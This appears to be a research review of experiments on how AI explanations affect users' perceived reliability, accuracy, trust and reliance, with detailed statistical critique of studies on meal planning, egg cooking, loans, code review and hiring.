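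By the same reasoning, the probability that some of six groups show a significant rise and others don't is 1 − *P*⁶ − (1 − *P*)⁶, which is 97% when *P* is one half. So Chen and colleagues would almost certainly have found this mix even if all six aids had raised perceived reliability by the same amount. Their results therefore can't show that explanations raise perceived reliability and that confidence levels don't. Bland and Altman recommend comparing the groups' final scores directly, adjusting for each person's starting score.

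Comparing reliability with trust requires a slightly different test, because the same people rated both. The researcher would subtract each participant's change in trust from their change in perceived reliability, then test whether the average difference is distinguishable from zero. Someone who went from 5 to 6 on reliability and from 5 to 4 on trust would have a difference of 2. Chen and colleagues report no test of this kind.

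The visual group's average score would be 1.00. With 18 people, a paired t-test, the usual test for an average like this, would give a significant result only if the standard deviation of their scores was below about 2.0. The standard deviation measures how much people's scores differ, and it would be large here if some people scored 4 and others scored −2.

The researchers did not report that number, but we can guess it from the standard deviations they did report. In the visual group, these were 0.99 before and 0.67 after for reliability, and 1.11 before and 0.91 after for trust. If each person's four answers were unrelated, the standard deviation of the scores would be about 1.9, just under the limit. But people who give one question a high rating usually rate the next one high too, which would tend to lower the standard deviation. The gap in the visual group would therefore probably be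 statistically significant.

The result for the text group is less clear. Its gap is slightly larger, at 1.11 points, but people's answers varied more. The same calculation gives a standard deviation of about 2.5, and the limit for that group is about 2.2. Whether the gap is statistically significant depends on how closely each person's answers were related. Chen and colleagues planned to release their data on publication, and anyone with it could run both tests in a few minutes.

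### How little 18 people can show about trust

If a test finds no significant change in trust, trust may have stayed the same, or the study may have been too small to detect a change. Treating such a result as proof that trust stayed the same is another of the ten mistakes that Makin and Orban de Xivry list.

In the visual group, trust fell by 0.28 points on average. If people's changes in trust had a standard deviation of 1.3, which is plausible given the printed figures, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.9 to +0.4. The data are therefore roughly compatible with any average change from a loss of nearly a whole point to a gain more than half as large as the rise in perceived reliability.

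Before the experiment, Chen and colleagues calculated that 18 people per group would give them an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.60, which is large by the usual conventions. Assuming the same spread of 1.3, the average trust rating would have had to change by about 0.9 points for them to have that chance. If visual explanations had raised trust by half a point, a group of 18 would have shown a significant rise only about one time in three.

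Makin and Orban de Xivry also explain that only large effects reach significance in a small sample, so significant effects are often overestimates. The 0.72-point rise in reliability may therefore be smaller in a larger study, and the gap between reliability and trust may shrink with it.

To show that trust stayed flat, researchers would need an equivalence test. They would decide in advance what size of change is too small to matter, perhaps a quarter of a point in either direction, and then show that the whole confidence interval lies inside that range. With a standard deviation of 1.3, this would take more than 100 people in a single group even if the average change were exactly zero, but the experiment had only 108 people across six groups.

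### Why the most trusting people reported less trust

Disappointed expectations are one possible reason why trust scores fell among people who started high and rose among those in the middle, but the same pattern can appear when nobody's trust has changed.

The reason is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. *Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate* (2023) gives the example of a beginner at darts who averages 16 points a round. After happening to score 27, the beginner will probably do worse in the next round, with no loss of skill. Ratings also vary by chance. A person may answer 7 because she is in a good mood, or because ChatGPT helped her that morning, and her second answer is likely to be closer to her usual one.

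Sorting people by their first answer makes this effect visible. Makin and Orban de Xivry describe a hypothetical study that sorts brain cells by their activity before a treatment. After the treatment, the quiet cells are more active and the busy cells are less active, but pure noise could produce the same pattern.

The text group's averages show how strong the effect could be. Trust averaged 5.17 before the task and 4.89 after it. Suppose the two sets of answers had a correlation of only 0.3, which is plausible because the two questions are so different. People who first answered 7 would then give about 5.5 the second time, on average, and people who first answered 4 would give about 4.5. Trust would fall by one and a half points among the most trusting and rise by half a point among those in the middle, even if no one's expectations were disappointed. The scale adds to this, because someone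 who starts at 7 can't go higher.

Regression to the mean doesn't explain why the average fell in every group, since the researchers didn't pick people for their high trust. It also doesn't fit the confidence-level group especially well, because most people there gave much the same answer both times. With 18 people in that group, though, the similarity may be chance.

*Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* (2013) warns that it is easy to mistake regression to the mean for the effect of a programme without an equivalent comparison group. A group that saw the AI's choices without any aid would have helped here. Trust would also have fallen among the most trusting people in that group, so only a steeper fall among the most trusting people who saw explanations would suggest disappointment with the explanations.

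## Other experiments that rate reliability, accuracy and trust separately

Other researchers have avoided some of the meal experiment's problems by repeating the same questions, asking several questions about each concept, or giving some participants advice without explanations. Their results mostly don't support the idea that explanations generally raise perceived reliability but not trust. In one experiment both ratings rose, and in another neither rose significantly. Only a study of code review found a result roughly similar to that of the meal planner experiment.

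### Cooking eggs with and without explanations

In the egg-cooker experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues gave 213 people all 19 statements of Körber's questionnaire twice, with the same wording each time. Participants tried to soft-boil eggs on a simulated machine by adjusting numbers such as the egg's mass, its starting temperature and the altitude of the kitchen. An optimisation program suggested a value for each number, but some suggestions were wrong. Participants had five tries at each egg and learned after each try whether they had undercooked or overcooked it.

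Participants first cooked three eggs with only the suggested values, then filled in the questionnaire. Next they cooked three different eggs with an explanation of which values to leave alone and how to adjust the rest, and filled in the questionnaire again. A third of the participants got the explanation as a list of rules, a third as a bar chart, and a third as text written by GPT-4. The table shows average scores out of 5, without and with explanations.

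| Subscale | Rules | Bar chart | Text | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability/Competence | 3.2 to 3.4 | 3.4 to 3.5 | 3.4 to 3.5 | 3.3 to 3.4 |
| Trust in Automation | 2.8 to 3.2 | 3.3 to 3.5 | 3.2 to 3.4 | 3.1 to 3.4 |
| Understanding/Predictability | 3.2 to 3.2 | 3.3 to 3.4 | 3.3 to 3.3 | 3.3 to 3.3 |
| Familiarity | 2.0 to 2.4 | 2.2 to 2.5 | 2.1 to 2.2 | 2.1 to 2.4 |
| Intention of Developers | 3.3 to 3.3 | 3.5 to 3.5 | 3.4 to 3.4 | 3.4 to 3.4 |
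| Propensity to Trust | 2.7 to 2.9 | 3.0 to 3.0 | 2.8 to 2.9 | 2.8 to 3.0 |

Trust and perceived reliability both rose significantly across all 213 people in this experiment (p < 0.001). Trust rose by about twice as many points in every format, but people's answers to the two trust statements also varied more. Relative to that variation, the two rises were about the same size, at roughly 0.4 standard deviations with rules and 0.2 with the bar chart or text. These figures are approximate because the researchers rounded their averages to one decimal place.

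The researchers count significant rises on five of the six subscales with rules, three with the bar chart and one with text, but they found no significant differences when they compared the formats directly. The five for rules may include the total score, because only four of the printed averages changed. If the researchers counted the total for every format, text explanations didn't significantly raise any single subscale.

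### Did explanations raise the ratings, or did practice?

Participants in this experiment received explanations only after they had cooked a practice egg and three others, with feedback after every try. Chakraborty and colleagues used a different egg each time so that nobody could reuse an old answer, but participants could still have got better at correcting an undercooked egg. No group cooked all six eggs without explanations, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from practice.

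The explanations may not be the only reason some subscale scores rose. Familiarity, which measures people's experience with similar systems, rose by 0.3 points, as much as trust did. It is not obvious how an explanation would add to that experience, but using an egg cooker for half an hour would. Propensity to trust also rose, though it is supposed to be a fairly stable trait. The score for understanding and predictability, which explanations ought to raise first, stayed at 3.3. However, understanding did rise on two questions that the researchers wrote themselves, from 3.38 to 3.92 for the AI's recommendations and from 3.12 to 3.70 for the machine.

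Participants also did much better in the second half, when they had explanations. They cooked 344 of 639 eggs perfectly (54%), compared with 185 of 639 (29%) without explanations. Practice may have contributed, but the explanations were also very good hints. For an ostrich egg, the slider for yolk temperature ran from 60 to 90 °C, and the explanation narrowed this to between 61 and 62, where the right answer was 62. In one caption, the researchers call the explanations the recommendations of an "advanced AI system".

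Someone who has ruined several eggs and then starts getting them right will probably think better of the system, even if she has no idea why its new advice works. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that good results may have influenced how well people thought they understood the system. Good results could also have influenced the ratings of reliability and trust. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reliability and trust ratings can rise together, but weaker evidence that giving reasons makes them rise.

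### Loan decisions with a proper control group

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), 306 people decided whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. They first decided alone, then saw an AI's prediction and could change their minds. The AI was right about seven of the ten. One group of 61 people saw only the prediction. The meal and egg experiments lacked such a control group.

The other four groups could also explore explanations showing which facts about the applicant most affected the prediction, what would have changed it, and how it changed when the user edited the applicant's details. One group used a dashboard, two used chatbots with scripted conversations, and one used a chatbot that ran on GPT-4. The researchers recruited the GPT-4 group in a follow-up, so its results are less comparable with the rest.

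After the task, participants responded to the statements from three of Körber's subscales. People who had used the dashboard or a scripted chatbot scored significantly higher than the control group on Understanding/Predictability. Scores for Reliability/Competence and for trust did not differ significantly between groups, though the control group had the lowest average on all three subscales.

With the loans, explanations raised understanding but did not clearly change reliability or trust, almost the reverse of the egg result, where reliability and trust rose but the understanding subscale did not. The explanations also helped people less with the loan task. The control group got 62% of its decisions right and the groups with explanations got between 63% and 67%, which was not a significant improvement, whereas success with the eggs nearly doubled. People may base their ratings of reliability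 and trust mostly on how well the task goes when they use the system. Two experiments with different tasks can't establish that, but it would explain why explanations sometimes raise both ratings and sometimes raise neither.

The loan experiment could also easily have missed a rise as small as most of those in the egg experiment, because the researchers planned the original four groups to detect a medium-sized difference at a strict significance threshold of 0.0125. Participants risked very little by depending on the AI, too, since they earned a bonus of five pence for each correct decision on top of a £4 payment.

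Much of the variation in the scores came from the participants themselves. Their propensity to trust automated systems correlated at 0.77 with trust in this system and at 0.68 with Reliability/Competence, but only at 0.47 with Understanding/Predictability. If people mostly arrive with an opinion of automation, ten loan decisions and some charts may not change it much, while their sense of understanding has more room to change. However, participants seem to have rated their propensity at the end, along with everything else, so a good or bad session may have influenced those answers too and inflated the correlations.

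### A drone study that can't settle the matter

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design for a different task. Its 57 participants, all with some experience of AI, checked 20 alerts from a system that detects cyberattacks on drones. The system gave the correct verdict on 14 of the alerts. One group saw only the system's verdict, one also had a dashboard of explanations, and one could ask a chatbot about them.

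The researchers used three of Körber's subscales, so they could have shown whether explanations affected perceived reliability and trust differently. They published only one combined trust score for each explanation group, 4.20 for the dashboard and 4.23 for the chatbot, and none for the control group. These scores show that people trusted the two interfaces about equally, but not whether explanations raised trust or how reliable people thought the system was.

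The paper's table of participants' behaviour has a more serious problem. Four of its five rows match the loan study's results for the corresponding groups to the second decimal place, including averages, standard deviations and test statistics. The fifth row has the same test statistic but two different averages. Separate experiments on loans and drones, with different numbers of people, would almost never produce such a match.

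The test statistics also fit the loan study better. Both papers report a test statistic of 38.26 for how often people kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong, which is one of the matching rows. The loan study's averages and standard deviations imply a value close to that for its 306 people in five groups, but the printed figures imply only about 10 for the drone study's 57 people in three groups. Until someone explains the match, the drone study can't be used as evidence either way.

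### Trust in an AI code reviewer

In software companies, programmers review each other's changes before adding them to a product, and many now get a review from an AI as well. Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, asked 34 people with programming experience to accept or reject nine real changes to Python code. GPT-4o reviewed each change, and participants saw its output in three versions, with three changes for each version:

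- The bare version contained only a recommendation to accept or reject the change.
- The intermediate version added a list of review comments, averaging 320 words, that gave reasons for the recommendation.
- The full version also highlighted the relevant pieces of code. When participants moved the cursor over one, they saw a more detailed explanation of the comment about it.

After each version, participants rated seven statements from a trust scale that Hoffman and colleagues designed for explainable AI. Average trust was 3.99 out of 5 for the full version, 3.77 for the intermediate version and 3.41 for the bare version. Trust differed significantly across the three versions (p = 0.0006). Between pairs of versions, only the difference between the full and bare versions remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

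The scale produces one total and has no separate reliability score, but the researchers also tested each statement.

| Statement, in short | p-value for the effect of the version |
|---|---|
| I am confident in it and it works well | 0.0001 |
| It is very reliable and always correct | 0.0021 |
| It does better than a human novice | 0.0031 |
| I like using it to make decisions | 0.0115 |
| I feel safe relying on it for right answers | 0.0772 |
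| It works quickly | 0.1082 |
| It is very predictable | 0.2387 |

Ratings of the reliability statement changed along with the total, but ratings of the statement about feeling safe did not change significantly. This resembles the meal planner result, since feeling safe enough to rely on a system is close to being willing to depend on it. The statement about making decisions is also fairly close to that willingness, and its ratings did change. But under a stricter threshold that accounts for the seven tests, only the first three results in the table remain significant, and all three concern how well the system performs.

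As with the meal ratings, a significant result next to a non-significant one doesn't show that the two differ. The average rating for every statement, including the one about feeling safe, was highest for the full version and lowest for the bare one. Once stable differences between people are set aside, the version accounts for about 17% of the variation in answers about reliability and about 7% in answers about feeling safe. With only 34 people, that gap could be due to chance, and the researchers didn't test it.

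The wording also makes the comparison harder. Agreeing with the reliability statement means agreeing both that the system is very reliable and that you can count on it to be right all the time, so the statement covers perceived accuracy too. The statement about feeling safe also mentions right answers. A participant who thinks the system is usually right, and would rely on it with some checking, could reasonably give the two statements almost any pair of scores.

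Gao and colleagues also found a bug in the code that shuffled the tasks. It paired some sets of code changes with some versions more often than with others, so part of the difference between versions may come from the code changes people reviewed. Each participant also used all three versions, so someone who had just seen a review with detailed reasons might rate a bare "reject" more harshly than someone who had not.

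The researchers showed participants only recommendations that matched the project's real decision, so higher trust was reasonable in this experiment. A fuller explanation of a bad recommendation might have lowered both perceived reliability and trust.

### Explanations can change perceived accuracy on their own

Körber's questionnaire has no separate score for accuracy, so the egg and loan experiments can't show whether perceived accuracy changes with perceived reliability or with trust. Other researchers have asked about accuracy directly, and their results suggest that people's estimates depend on how an explanation looks as well as on how often the system is right.

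In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed people 40 photos of cats and dogs, each with a label supposedly from an image classifier. Some participants saw each photo with only its label. Others also saw red boxes over the parts of the photo that had supposedly determined the label. The researchers drew these boxes by hand. The meaningful boxes covered features such as eyes, ears and snouts, and the meaningless ones covered things like background trees or a plain patch of fur. Other people rated the boxes beforehand, and the researchers redrew or dropped any that didn't come across as intended.

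The labels were correct 95% of the time for some participants and 70% of the time for others, so the researchers could compare explanations while holding accuracy constant. People who saw meaningless explanations significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy. They could easily tell whether each label was right, because the photos showed only cats and dogs, but a correct label of "dog" apparently seemed less like a success to them when it was based on a tree.

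That participant has a point, because a classifier that recognises dogs by the trees behind them will probably fail on a dog indoors. If she expects failures like that, she may be thinking about the system's future reliability when she answers a question about its past accuracy. Nourani and colleagues expected perceived accuracy to have implications for trust, but they mainly measured accuracy, so their result doesn't show whether trust fell by the same amount.

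Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied how sure people were that a language model had answered multiple-choice and short-answer questions correctly. People tended to overestimate the model's accuracy when they saw its normal explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate.

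The researchers then changed the explanations to reflect how confident the model was in each answer. This brought people's confidence closer to the model's and helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. An explanation can therefore make people's judgments of accuracy better or worse, depending on whether it indicates the chance of an error. The researchers describe the effect of length as an influence on "user trust", but they report people's confidence in the answers, which is closer to perceived accuracy.

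### When accuracy ratings drift by themselves

Honeycutt and colleagues had people rate both accuracy and trust in their three experiments on user feedback. They varied the feedback people could give the system but did not compare versions with and without explanations. Their results are still relevant to the other studies because they show how people rate a system that stays the same.

In the first experiment, 107 people checked whether a system had found the human faces in 90 photos. Some only marked each result as right or wrong, while others also corrected the boxes that the system had drawn. The system was right 80% of the time throughout. Correcting the boxes had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy, though the drop in perceived accuracy was borderline (p = 0.050). People who corrected boxes did think the system had changed more for the worse. The researchers write in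 their abstract that correcting the boxes lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, but that was the result of an earlier version of the experiment.

The trust score also needs careful interpretation, because a rise in perceived reliability alone would have raised it. The researchers combined three statements adapted from Madsen and Gregor's scale, which covered whether the system performed reliably, whether its outputs were as good as a highly competent person's, and how easy it was to follow. None of the statements covered whether people would depend on the system.

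The other two experiments used a classifier that decided whether a passage came from a history or a computer science textbook and highlighted the five words that most influenced its decision. The illusion of rising accuracy appeared in both groups tested, first 144 online workers and then 94 students. The students saw the passages in varied orders, so one particular order can't explain the result. The students also came to find the highlighted words more relevant.

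These drifts appeared whether or not people gave feedback. Ratings could have drifted in the same way between the two questionnaires in the meal and egg experiments. The explanations may have caused the drift in the textbook experiments, but every participant saw the highlighted words, so there was no group without them for comparison. Participants also rated trust only once, at the end, so nobody knows whether it rose along with perceived accuracy.

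Nourani and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Holliday, Wilson and Stumpf in which people without explanations lost trust in a system over time, while people with explanations tended to trust it more at the beginning. If trust tends to decline as people discover a system's faults, a flat trust score after a session with explanations could mean that the explanations prevented a decline, but showing this requires a control group.

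### Earlier signs of uneven effects

Well before language models, researchers noticed that explanations affect some judgements more than others. In 2007, Weiquan Wang and Izak Benbasat studied explanations in a program that recommended products to online shoppers. They measured beliefs in the program's competence, benevolence and integrity, which are similar to the three in Mayer and colleagues' model.

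Different kinds of explanation raised different beliefs about the program. Using explanations of how it reached its recommendations raised shoppers' belief in its competence and benevolence. Explanations of why it asked its questions raised belief in its benevolence. Guidance about trade-offs between product features raised belief in its integrity, perhaps because an adviser who admits that a better product costs more seems honest.

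This result helps explain how perceived reliability and trust can diverge. The text explanations in the meal experiment were about nutrients and contained nothing about whose interests the AI served. On Wang and Benbasat's account, such explanations could well strengthen users' belief in the AI's competence more than their belief in its integrity, and trust depends on both. But Wang and Benbasat measured these beliefs rather than perceived reliability, and a company running a shopping program can have a motive to push expensive products that researchers testing a meal planner at a university lack.

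A year later, Henriette Cramer and colleagues tested explanations in a program that recommended works of art. People who felt they understood the program trusted it more, but the researchers found no evidence that making it transparent raised trust directly, according to the summary in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019). The explanations did make people more willing to accept the recommendations. This resembles the split between perceived reliability and trust, but accepting a recommendation is not the same as judging the program reliable.

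Cramer's team suggested that transparency had also let people see what the program could not do and which of their preferences it had left out, and that this cancelled out any gain in trust. Suppose someone loves a painting for its colours, and the program suggests another one with the explanation that both show ships. She may like the new painting and accept it, but she has also learned that the suggestion wasn't based on what she cares about. A user who likes ships would trust the program more. Average trust could then stay the same even though each user's trust had changed.

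### The results side by side

The table lists what changed significantly and what did not. For experiments that compared groups, a rise means a higher score than in the comparison group.

| Study | Explanation | Measures | Moved | Did not clearly move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Text or labelled photos of meals | Single questions, reworded between ratings | Perceived reliability rose | Perceived accuracy, trust |
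| Chakraborty and colleagues | Rules, bar chart or text with ranges to try | All six Körber subscales | Reliability/Competence, trust, familiarity and propensity to trust rose | Understanding/Predictability, developers' intentions |
| *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* | Dashboard or chatbot | Three Körber subscales | Understanding/Predictability rose | Reliability/Competence, trust |
| Gao and colleagues | Review comments, with or without details linked to the code | Seven-statement trust scale | Total trust and the reliability statement rose | The statement about feeling safe |
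| Nguyen and colleagues | Dashboard or chatbot | One combined trust score | No usable result | No usable result |
| Honeycutt and colleagues | None compared; feedback varied | Perceived accuracy, three-statement trust score | Perceived accuracy drifted over time | Trust did not differ by type of feedback |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Longer written explanations | Confidence in answers | Confidence rose | Actual accuracy |
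| Nourani and colleagues | Meaningless boxes on photos | Perceived accuracy | People underestimated accuracy | No trust result |
| Wang and Benbasat | How, why and trade-off explanations | Three trusting beliefs | Different beliefs rose with different explanations | No separate reliability result |
| Cramer and colleagues | Reasons for art recommendations | Acceptance, trust | Acceptance rose | Trust |

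Only the meal, egg and loan experiments scored perceived reliability and trust separately, both with and without explanations. Perceived reliability rose without trust rising only in the meal experiment, which had by far the smallest groups. The code-review study would be a second case if its single statements about reliability and feeling safe counted as measures of perceived reliability and trust. These are too few experiments to estimate how often the pattern occurs, but it is clearly not the usual result so far.

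## Experiments that compare what people say with what they do

Most of the results so far are ratings, and people can rate an AI system one way and use it another. In the meal-planning experiment, Chen and colleagues found that people who saw explanations rated the AI as more reliable but did not clearly follow it more selectively. In one experiment by other researchers who studied ratings and behaviour together, explanations led people to follow wrong advice more closely, while ratings of trust and competence stayed the same.

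### Three ways to measure reliance

The simplest measure of reliance is agreement, the share of a person's final answers that match the AI's. It tends to overstate reliance because people would have given many of the same answers alone. For example, someone who can see that a photo shows a dog will agree with a classifier's "dog" label without relying on it.

Measuring switching avoids this problem. The researcher records each person's answer before she sees the AI's, then counts how often she changes to the AI's answer when the two disagree. But, as in the meal-planning experiment, answering first may make people rely on the AI less than they normally would. This measure also does not count a person who guessed, saw that the AI agreed, and kept her guess for that reason.

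When the answers are numbers, researchers can measure distance instead. A common formula, the Weight of Advice, divides how far the person moved by how far away the advice was:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a recruiter scores an applicant 70 out of 100, then changes the score to 60 after an AI suggests 30. She has moved 10 of the 40 points towards the advice, so the weight she gave it is 0.25. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the AI and 1 if she had adopted its number. Without her first score, a researcher would know only that her final score was 30 points from the AI's, and would need a comparison group to tell whether the AI influenced her.

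All three measures can change while ratings stay the same. A trust question measures a general opinion, but reliance comes from many small decisions, which also depend on how sure the person is of her own answer and how much work it would take to check the AI's. A number on the screen can even shift her estimate towards it when she thinks the number is wrong, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

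### Job applicants with scores 40 points too low

In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked 218 people, about 40% of whom had experience as recruiters, to judge six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants read each CV with an algorithm's suitability score, from 0 to 100%, and then gave their own score.

For three applicants, the algorithm's score matched the average judgement of six psychology graduate students in a pilot study. For the other three, the researchers lowered the score by 40 points, so an applicant the students had rated 60% on average got 20%. Every participant saw both kinds of score, in two blocks of three.

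Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as work experience and final grade, had raised or lowered the score. When the score was too low, the researchers shifted the bars down as well. One chart showed an applicant's final grade as a strong negative and her English as a negative, although her CV listed an above-average grade and fluent English. The researchers hoped people would compare the chart with the CV and notice the mistake.

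After each applicant, participants said how much they trusted the algorithm. After each block, they rated its competence using four statements from Madsen and Gregor's scale, such as that it used appropriate methods. Perceived competence is related to perceived reliability, which the experiment did not measure. The researchers measured reliance as the distance between the participant's score and the algorithm's, with a smaller distance meaning more reliance.

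The charts made people feel they understood the algorithm better. They rated their understanding at 3.04 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.58 for people without charts. The table shows how strongly seeing the charts correlated with the other measures.

| Measure | Correlation with seeing explanations |
|---|---|
| Perceived competence | −0.04 |
| Trust | −0.04 |
| Distance from accurate scores | −0.05 |
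| Distance from inaccurate scores | −0.17 |

Only the last correlation is statistically significant. People with charts stayed closer to the scores that were too low, but they did not trust the algorithm more or think it more competent. The effect was small, probably a few points on the 100-point scale.

The flat trust rating is more convincing here than in the meal-planning experiment, where each group had only 18 people. This experiment had 218 participants and found a correlation of −0.04, so the charts are unlikely to have raised trust by more than about a fifth of a standard deviation.

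Some of the statistics Hunsicker and colleagues report are wrong. For the overall effect of explanations on distance, they give F(1, 216) = 6.40 and p < 0.001, but that F-value corresponds to a p-value of about 0.012. The conclusion still holds, because their direct comparison for the inaccurate scores gave p = 0.003 after correction for multiple tests.

People noticed that something was wrong with the low scores, moving an average of 27 points away from them, compared with 15 points from the accurate ones. But the low scores were 40 points too low, so people's own scores were still at least 13 points too low on average. When the advice was accurate, moving away from it made their scores less accurate than the advice.

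### How a surprising output lowered trust

The inaccurate scores lowered trust, and Hunsicker and colleagues tested whether this happened through expectation violation, a mismatch between the expected and actual output. After each applicant, participants rated how far they agreed that the algorithm had returned a value they expected.

The researchers used a mediation analysis, which splits an effect into a part that runs through a third variable, here expectation violation, and a part that doesn't. Expectation violation was 0.62 points lower for accurate scores than for inaccurate ones, and each extra point of violation was associated with 0.72 points less trust. Multiplying the two gives 0.45 points of trust, as large as the whole effect of accuracy on trust.

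| Outcome | Total effect of accurate scores | Part through expectation violation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived competence | +0.18 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Trust | +0.44 | +0.45 | −0.01 |
| Distance from the algorithm's score | −12.29 | −5.32 | −6.98 |

Expectation violation accounts for the full effect on competence and trust, where the remaining effects are too small to distinguish from zero, but for less than half of the effect on behaviour. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that anchoring may explain part of the rest, since a number can influence people whether or not they expected it.

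This analysis has weaknesses. The researchers controlled how accurate the scores were, but not how surprised people felt. Participants also answered the questions about expectation and trust together, so someone annoyed by a score could have marked both down. The researchers originally planned to test perceived competence as the link between accuracy and trust, but they changed the model while writing the paper.

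The analysis is also about wrong outputs, not explanations. The charts were meant to make people more surprised by the wrong scores, but they didn't. Expectation violation might still matter when an explanation itself is surprising, but the researchers didn't test that.

The charts changed neither perceived competence nor trust. The two correlated at 0.64, so people who thought the algorithm competent usually trusted it more. But this correlation was much weaker than those between the sliders in the skin-lesion study by Ventura and colleagues, so participants seem to have treated competence and trust as somewhat different things.

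People who trusted the algorithm more also tended to stay closer to its scores (the correlation between trust and distance was −0.52). A researcher could have used the trust ratings to predict which participants would rely on the algorithm most and still have completely missed the effect of the charts.

Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that a feeling of understanding is enough to make people follow a system. This fits the ratings better than their other suggestion, that people may take the presence of an explanation as a sign that a system is trustworthy. If they did, trust should have risen, and it didn't. The charts may also have changed how people read the CVs. Someone who sees a long negative bar next to "final grade" might decide that a good grade isn't so impressive, without forming any opinion of the algorithm.

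### Leaving responsibility to the AI

People might also follow advice because they feel the AI is responsible for the result. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) studied this by asking 200 people whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants could change their first answer after seeing the AI's answer. About half also saw which features of the car had pushed the AI towards its answer.

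The researchers altered some of the data so that the AI was right only half the time. They never told participants which answers were right. On average, participants switched from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times and from right to wrong 1.0 times. In total, the AI's advice led the 200 participants to correct about 120 wrong answers and abandon about 199 right ones.

After the task, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed, and how far the outcome was due to the AI. Matschak and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to the ratings and the harmful switches, the ones from right to wrong. Perceived transparency was linked to harmful switching in three ways:

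- The direct link was −0.255, meaning that people who found the AI more transparent made fewer harmful switches if their other ratings were the same.
- The link through perceived competence was +0.211, because people who found the AI transparent also thought it more competent, and those people made more harmful switches.
- The link through responsibility was +0.217, because people who found the AI transparent also gave it more responsibility for the outcome.

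These add up to +0.173, so the people who found the AI more transparent made more harmful switches overall.

Matschak and colleagues call the competence rating "competence-based trust". In this report's terms, it measures perceived competence, because its four statements are about whether the AI is capable and knowledgeable at estimating car prices, and none is about willingness to depend on it.

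The evidence about explanations themselves is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, with a correlation of 0.23. But their correlations with harmful switching, responsibility and perceived competence were only about 0.10, too weak to be significant with 200 people. In the model, the indirect effect of explanations on harmful switching through transparency is 0.192 × 0.173, or about 0.03.

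The direction of the responsibility effect is also uncertain, because participants gave their ratings after all twelve decisions. One statement they rated was that the outcome was largely due to the AI's estimation. For someone who had switched to the AI's answer five times, that was true, so her switching would explain her rating.

Being able to blame someone else is still a plausible reason why reliance could grow without trust. If a used-car dealer's employee expects the software company to be blamed for a bad price, she has less reason to check the price, whatever she thinks of the software.

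### Higher ratings with little change in behaviour

*User Reliance on AI Support for Collaborative Partner Selection* (Matej Hrkalovic, Dudzik and colleagues, 2026) found almost the reverse of the job-applicant result. The researchers asked 397 people in the UK to design an ideal partner for two tasks by dividing 100 points among sociability, attractiveness, trustworthiness and competence. One task was a money game in which both players did best if they trusted each other, and the other was a set of reasoning problems.

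After a first attempt, participants got help from an AI and could revise their profile. One group saw a recommended division of points, and another saw a recommendation with an explanation. A third group got a "knowledge nudge", information about the traits that matter for the task, without any numbers. The table compares the first two groups.

| Measure | Recommendation only | With explanation |
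|---|---|---|
| Perceived intellectual capability, out of 7 | 5.19 | 5.61 |
| Trust, out of 7 | 4.81 | 5.23 |
| Relied on the AI in the money game | 29% | 30% |
| Relied on the AI in the reasoning task | 27% | 33% |

Perceived capability and trust were both 0.42 points higher with explanations. The researchers tested all three groups together instead of comparing these two, but judging by the printed averages and standard deviations, both differences are much too large to be due to chance. The differences in reliance are small enough to be due to chance. People in the nudge group gave the highest ratings.

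In the study by Matej Hrkalovic and colleagues, trust rose as much as perceived capability, but the questionnaire could hardly have shown a gap between them. The two scores correlated at 0.92 to 0.94, so the researchers dropped trust from their main analysis. On the trust scale, participants rated whether the AI gave good advice, acted truthfully and could be relied on, and the first of these is nearly a question about capability.

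The measure of reliance was also rough. Each profile had four numbers, so the researchers couldn't use the usual Weight of Advice. They calculated how similar the final profile was to the AI's, on a scale where 1 means identical proportions, and counted a person as relying on the advice if their revised profile scored above 0.978. Someone who moved a long way towards the advice but stopped short of the threshold counted as not relying on it. Someone who started close to the advice and moved slightly away could still count as relying on it.

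The researchers report that the type of help significantly affected reliance in the reasoning task, but this result is weak evidence about explanations. The test treated recommendation, explanation and nudge as three steps on a scale, and the nudge group had the highest reliance, at 44%. Nudges contained no numbers to compare with, so the researchers judged reliance in that group by how people ranked the traits instead.

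They also conclude that perceived capability predicts reliance. Their model shows a clear link in both tasks, but the simple correlations with reliance are only 0.10 and 0.13, close to those for trust (0.09 and 0.12). A correlation of 0.13 means that the rating accounts for less than 2% of the variation in who followed the AI. The link looks stronger in the model because the model holds perceived social skill constant. People who rated the AI as intelligent usually rated it as socially skilled too, but among people who gave it similar intelligence ratings, those who rated its social skill higher tended to rely on it less.

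### The explanations people trust most

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues found in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020) that people don't necessarily decide best with the explanations they trust most. The researchers showed people 24 photos of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI also answered and was right 75% of the time.

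One kind of explanation listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised, and the other showed four meals it had classed as similar. People trusted and preferred the ingredient lists but were better at spotting the AI's errors when they saw the similar meals. A list can make an error obvious, such as mistaking beets for bacon, but perhaps people didn't read the lists closely enough to benefit.

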